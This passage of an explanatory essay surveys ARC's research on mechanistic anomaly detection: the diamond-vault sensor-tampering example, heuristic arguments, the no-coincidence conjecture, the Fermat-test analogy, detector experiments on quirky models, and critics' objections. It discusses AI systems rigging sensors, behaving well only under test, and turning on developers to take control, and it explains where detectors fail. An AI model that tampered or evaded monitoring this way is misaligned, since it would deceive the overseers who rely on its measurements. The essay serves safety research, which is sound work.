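On trusted cases, the predictor forecasts that the cameras will keep showing a diamond. This forecast is very specific, because millions of pixels have to form a picture of a diamond, the views from different cameras have to fit together, and the diamond has to keep its shape and position from frame to frame. Christiano wants an explanation of the forecast that mentions only the weights and the inputs, not the fact that training fitted the predictor to reality. For example, the predictor might represent a stable arrangement of atoms and calculate the light they reflect, which gives nearly the same picture every time.

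Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two camera frames. The predictor still predicts the same picture, but the arrangement of atoms has changed, so the explanation no longer applies. If the robber rigs the camera instead, the explanation fails at a different step, because light from the atoms no longer produces the picture. Christiano argues that even an atom-for-atom replica would break the explanation. A diamond normally stays the same because small disturbances don't move its atoms, whereas here an enormous disturbance happened to put identical atoms in the same places.

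The developer has to know that nobody tampered in the trusted cases, but not what tampering looks like. She also doesn't have to find the predictor's concept of a diamond, since the explanation can use whatever variables the predictor uses.

### Unusual inputs and unusual processing

Let *f(x)* be a number the network computes for input *x*, such as how strongly it predicts that the footage will show a diamond, and let E[*f*] be its average over the trusted data. For a new input *x\**, the developer asks how much of the deviation *f(x\*)* − E[*f*] comes from the mechanisms that make *f* vary on the trusted data.

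Suppose the outputs of two parts of a network add up to *f*. One part tracks the diamond and ranges from −1 to 1 on trusted data, with an average of 0. The other responds to rigged cameras and is always 0 on trusted data. One plan uses guard dogs, which never appear in the trusted data, and gets *f* = 1 entirely from the diamond part. Another plan looks ordinary but rigs the cameras, and gets *f* = 1 entirely from the camera part. A mechanistic detector should flag only the plan that rigs the cameras, whereas a detector that compares inputs would flag only the plan with the dogs.

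A real network may have thousands of mechanisms, and the developer doesn't know which of them amount to tampering. Christiano suggests a cautious rule. The developer assumes that the bad mechanisms together account for at most a small share *ε* of the trusted cases that look good. Any set of mechanisms that accounts for at least 1 − *ε* of those cases could then be the complete set of good ones. A new case passes only if every such set explains it.

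For example, suppose five mechanisms account for 80%, 15%, 4.5%, 0.4% and 0.1% of the good-looking trusted cases, and *ε* is 1%. Each of the three largest is too common to be tampering, so a new case that depends on one of them passes. The two smallest could both be bad, so a case that depends on either raises an alarm, even if the mechanism is legitimate but rare. If a billion legitimate mechanisms each accounted for a billionth of the cases, and *ε* were also a billionth, every case would raise an alarm. Christiano thinks such errors are manageable, because the developer can lower *ε* with cleaner data or ask the system for plans that rely on the mechanisms in their usual proportions.

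The rule also needs a limit on what counts as a set of mechanisms. If "everything except this case" were allowed, some set would always leave out the case in question, and no case would pass.

### Arguments that fall short of proof

Nobody expects to prove that a large network will keep predicting a diamond, so the plan needs a weaker kind of explanation. ARC's candidate is called a heuristic argument. It starts with an estimate that assumes quantities are independent, and the estimate is revised whenever someone points out a connection between them.

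Suppose a camera and a pressure plate each indicate a diamond in 90% of the trusted cases. If the two were independent, they would disagree in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases, but the predictor never predicts a disagreement. To explain this, a heuristic argument has to include the fact that both readings depend on whether the diamond is there, which lowers the expected rate of disagreement to zero. The argument could still be wrong, because another connection might change the estimate again.

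An argument of this kind differs from a statistical test. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a network that takes *n*-bit inputs and answers 0 or 1, for which a rough analysis predicts an average answer of 0. If the network answered 1 on all 100 inputs tried, a statistician would conclude that the average is close to 1. ARC's estimator would output 100/2ⁿ, which counts the inputs it checked and assumes nothing about the others. It may output 1 only after it is given a structural reason to do so. This caution is useful because a system that behaved well only when it recognised a test would convince the statistician without providing such a reason.

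Knowing the reasons for an outcome can also greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate its probability. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, and we know from the network's structure that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this directly from random runs would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about three million.

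ARC doesn't expect people to understand these arguments, which could be as long as the network's list of weights and just as incomprehensible. The plan only needs an algorithm that can use them.

### Does every striking regularity have a reason?

All this assumes that an explanation exists. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* supports this assumption with the mathematician Timothy Gowers's view that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect somebody to find out why, even if nobody could prove it.

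ARC made this precise for reversible circuits, which turn a string of bits into another string of the same length and never give two inputs the same output. For a circuit on 3*n* bits, the "coincidence" is that no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros.

With *n* = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such cases. The chance of having none is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, which is less than 10⁻⁴⁴⁰. Some circuits do have none, however. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten final ones, and anyone who notices how it works can see why no such case exists.

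The conjecture is that there is a single fast checking program *V* such that, for every circuit with the property, some reasonably short piece of advice makes *V* accept the circuit, while for 99% of random circuits no advice does. "Fast" and "reasonably short" mean that *V*'s running time and the advice's length grow no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size.

*V* accepts evidence that falls short of proof. Suppose a circuit leaves its first *n* bits alone and scrambles the other 2*n*. For *n* = 10, only 1,024 patterns matter, each with a 1 in 1,024 chance of violating the property, so the property holds with a probability of about 37%. Advice that points out the untouched bits makes the property unsurprising, so *V* has to accept it even for circuits of this type that lack the property. If the conjecture required *V* to reject every circuit without the property, it would imply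 that NP = coNP, a claim about short proofs that most complexity theorists think is false.

Some regularities need no explanation beyond chance. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, gives the example of a coincidence that has a 1% chance of occurring and takes 10 bits to specify. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 such coincidences, so about ten of them should occur by chance. The principle applies only when coincidences occur much more often than this.

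The conjecture is a structural assumption about how a computation is organised internally. It is weaker than the assumptions behind most methods that read activations, because it doesn't require the explanation to use human concepts, truth to be salient, or features to be represented linearly. ARC expects it to hold for all circuits, including the awkward predictors in the breaker's test cases. If it does, the developer could use it even in the worst case.

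The computational no-coincidence conjecture also gives a supervisor less than she needs. A short explanation might exist but be impossible to find, and an explanation of why a million cases look good might not distinguish the next case from them. The formal statement covers only one property of one type of circuit. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) formulated the conjecture in 2023. *A computational no-coincidence principle* says that ARC's whole agenda rests at least partly on its belief in the conjecture, though ARC had not worked on it directly for a while. The follow-up post *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* argues that a slightly weakened version would imply much stronger ones, given a further plausible assumption. Neither post proves the conjecture. ARC suspects that it is true but cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, and says that a refutation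 might lead ARC to change direction.

### A test that two kinds of number pass

Even with an explanation, a developer needs a fast way to tell which mechanism produced a new case. ARC's hardest example comes from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number *n* is prime. It picks a random smaller number *a*, divides *aⁿ* by *n*, and passes *n* if the remainder is *a*. With *a* = 2, the prime 7 passes because 2⁷ = 128 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, while 15 fails because 2¹⁵ leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15.

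Every prime passes the Fermat test, and nearly every other number fails it for some *a*. The exceptions, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every *a*. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. A number *n* passes for every *a* if it has no repeated prime factor and *p* − 1 divides *n* − 1 for each prime factor *p*. A prime meets this condition trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. 561 meets it because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560.

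In Christiano's analogy, passing the test corresponds to good measurements, a prime to a safe diamond, and a Carmichael number to tampering. A developer who picks numbers at random and keeps those that pass will almost always get primes. But if she searches for a number above 100 that passes and is also divisible by 11, she will get 561 or another Carmichael number, because no prime qualifies. A planner that searches for good-looking footage on a task where honest work rarely succeeds is similarly likely to find tampering.

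People can tell primes apart from composite numbers that pass the Fermat test, such as 561. The Rabin–Miller test uses the fact that if *n* is prime, only 1 and −1 leave a remainder of 1 when squared and divided by *n*. When divided by 561, 2²⁸⁰ leaves a remainder of 1, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. Since 67 is neither 1 nor −1 (equivalent to 560 here), 561 is not prime. But mathematicians knew the Fermat test long before they found a fast test without false positives, in the 1970s. Training might likewise produce a predictor that contains the equivalent of the Fermat test, and there might be no automatic way to turn it into the better test.

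ARC would most like to prove that any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms can be told apart efficiently. Christiano knew of no counterexample, but he gave only about a 20% chance that a version strong enough to rule out tampering is true. The claim is very ambitious because it would cover every circuit, and the lack of known counterexamples is weak evidence while nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms". The cryptographic limits on detecting backdoors are another reason for caution, though they concern circuits that an attacker has built to be unreadable.

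If the theorem is false, the problem affects more than anomaly detection. If no fast rule recognises tampering, training cannot produce an honest reporter, whatever penalties the developer adds and however good her labels are. Inspecting the network wouldn't help either, because there would be no fast rule to find. Christiano grants that such a predictor might not "know" about the tampering in any ordinary sense, but he still wants to rule it out because a planner that relied on it could do just as much harm.

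He suggests three ways forward in that case, and all of them need further assumptions:

- Developers could make the sensors so hard to fool that honest work is easier.
- They could make it impossible to fool the sensors by accident, then argue that whatever deliberately proposes such plans must be able to tell them from honest ones.
- They could define what it means for a system to know what is happening, and check that the system meets the definition.

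### Detectors on models with a planted quirk

Experiments so far have used simpler detectors. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose tried to detect when a model trained to answer correctly for "Alice" and wrongly for "Bob" was answering as it would for Bob (*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, 2025). In the original quirky models, a detector could succeed by noticing that the name was not Alice. The researchers therefore fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with 16 names that call for correct answers and 16 that call for the mistaken rule. The trusted data contained only easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and the test used hard questions with twelve other names of each kind.

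With more names, detection was no easier on any task except modular addition, and it was often much harder. Part of the success on earlier quirky models therefore probably came from the name.

A typical detector summarises the activations on trusted data by their average and their spread in every direction. It then scores a new case by its Mahalanobis distance from the average, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where trusted cases vary little. Other detectors compare a case with its nearest trusted neighbours, or use estimates of how much each part of the network affected the answer.

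The best detector that used only trusted data had an average AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. When detectors could also use the unlabelled test cases, the best averages were 0.94 and 0.79.

The averages conceal large differences between tasks. The table gives the mean AUROC across detectors and the best one for five of the ten tasks that Johnston and colleagues list:

| Task | Mistral, mean | Mistral, best | Llama, mean | Llama, best |
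|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

Llama had not learned the quirk on the hemisphere questions, so there was little to detect. It had learned the quirk on populations and sentiment, but on average the detectors still did about as well as guessing there. A developer also couldn't have picked the best detectors in the table, because the researchers identified them by their scores on labelled test cases.

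Most of the detectors that read activations made nearly the same distinctions. Scores from the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers. Detectors based on each part's effect on the answer were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60. They did worse overall, but in several cases they did modestly better than chance where the others failed completely. Simple combinations of the two kinds did not help.

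The detectors also did about as well on questions where Alice's and Bob's answers agree as on questions where they differ. That fits ARC's idea, since a different mechanism can produce the same answer. It would also make sense if the detectors respond to the network's representation of a Bob-like name rather than to how it works out the answer. None of these detectors looks for an explanation of the normal behaviour, so their failures are stronger evidence against simple substitutes for ARC's method than against the method itself. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such techniques may serve as weak detectors where the stakes are low.

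### New kinds of honest work

A detector that worked perfectly could still flag the wrong things. The diamond can appear safe because nobody tries to steal it, because a defence stops the thief, or because somebody rigs the sensors. If the trusted data contain no attempted thefts, a clever defence is also an abnormal reason for the diamond to appear safe, and the detector may treat it like tampering. Christiano, who pointed this out in 2022, thought a restricted system could still be very capable, and that flagging every new situation for review might be acceptable when the aim is to catch a system that turns on its developers.

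His proposed remedy needs at least two sensors. If nobody steals the diamond, or a defence succeeds, the camera's reading and the plate's reading have a common cause, which is that the diamond is safe. If a thief rigs both, their common cause is something else. The detector would therefore let new mechanisms explain why each sensor looks good, but require the mechanisms from the trusted data to explain why the sensors agree. A new defence passes this check because it works by keeping the diamond safe, which is the usual reason the sensors agree.

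David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, doubts that normal and abnormal causes can be told apart in this way. In his 2025 series of posts, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he imagines a thief who sends a swarm of tiny robots to steal the diamond. The security system shoots them down with its own swarm, and the diamond falls back into place. He finds it hard to believe that any principled rule would class this as the usual reason for the diamond appearing safe, but class rigged cameras as an unusual one. He also expects false alarms over much smaller novelties, such as an unfamiliar drill, while others at ARC expected them only in outlandish cases. He says the disagreement is hard to settle because nobody has a working algorithm whose alarms could be counted.

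He also describes a later version of the two-sensor idea, which uses the fragility of tampering. The developer asks the predictor what would happen if the system carried out only part of its plan. As with failed attempts, half of a tampering plan may leave the cameras disagreeing, while half of an honest plan should not. Matolcsi thinks this is clever and possibly useful, but he raises several problems:

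- Nobody has worked out how to remove part of a plan in a principled way, or what heuristic arguments would contribute.
- A plan with 20 steps has more than a million possible parts, so the developer would need an efficient way to search them.
- A system could hire people to rig the cameras. Half of that plan might be no hiring at all, in which case the cameras agree.
- As with Redwood's detectors, a system that protects its cameras from a thief would look guilty.

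Matolcsi has a different objection to using the method against a system that behaves well in training and then turns on its developers. Christiano hoped that such a system's answers would depend on its beliefs during training but on its strategy afterwards, which would count as different mechanisms. Matolcsi replies that a power-seeking system would act for its usual reason in both periods, which is that the action helps it gain power.

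A researcher at ARC, replying to the series, accepted much of this and listed false alarms among the most serious objections. He thinks the strongest case for the programme doesn't depend on anomaly detection. If ARC could apply heuristic arguments convincingly to neural networks, he expects they would be useful for something. That is a reasonable case for the research, but it doesn't solve the problem of tampering.

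### Where the programme stands

In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one of the center's researchers gives his own view of its current plan. He lists five ingredients and marks anomaly detection as "(Optional)". He writes that nobody has turned the hope for anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, that he cannot say how the method would work, and that it is mostly set aside for now.

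ARC now works mainly on estimation. It wants to predict a network's average behaviour from its weights at least as accurately as one could by running the network on random inputs for the same length of time. It can do this for some networks with random weights. For trained networks, it plans to build the explanation during training, recording new structure as it appears, because a finished network could in principle be cryptographically scrambled so that nobody could extract its structure in a reasonable time. The plan therefore assumes that the developer has access to the training process as well as the finished weights.

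Christiano returned to ARC as its executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* he describes two bets: that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks very likely, and that finding the explanation of a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network, to which he gives less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and expects that if the approach is failing, he will know within 6 to 12 months. ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard.

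Success at estimation would help with many dangers without any anomaly detector. In the discussion under his post, Christiano suggests using an estimator to predict how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated. This estimate should rise sharply when a system starts trying to take control. But if the system could tamper so thoroughly that an investigation would find nothing, the estimate would stay low. The developer would then have to ask what caused her observations as well as what they will be, which is the problem mechanistic anomaly detection was meant to solve. Christiano says ARC has not spent much time on this recently, because he expects the main bottleneck to be finding explanations at all.
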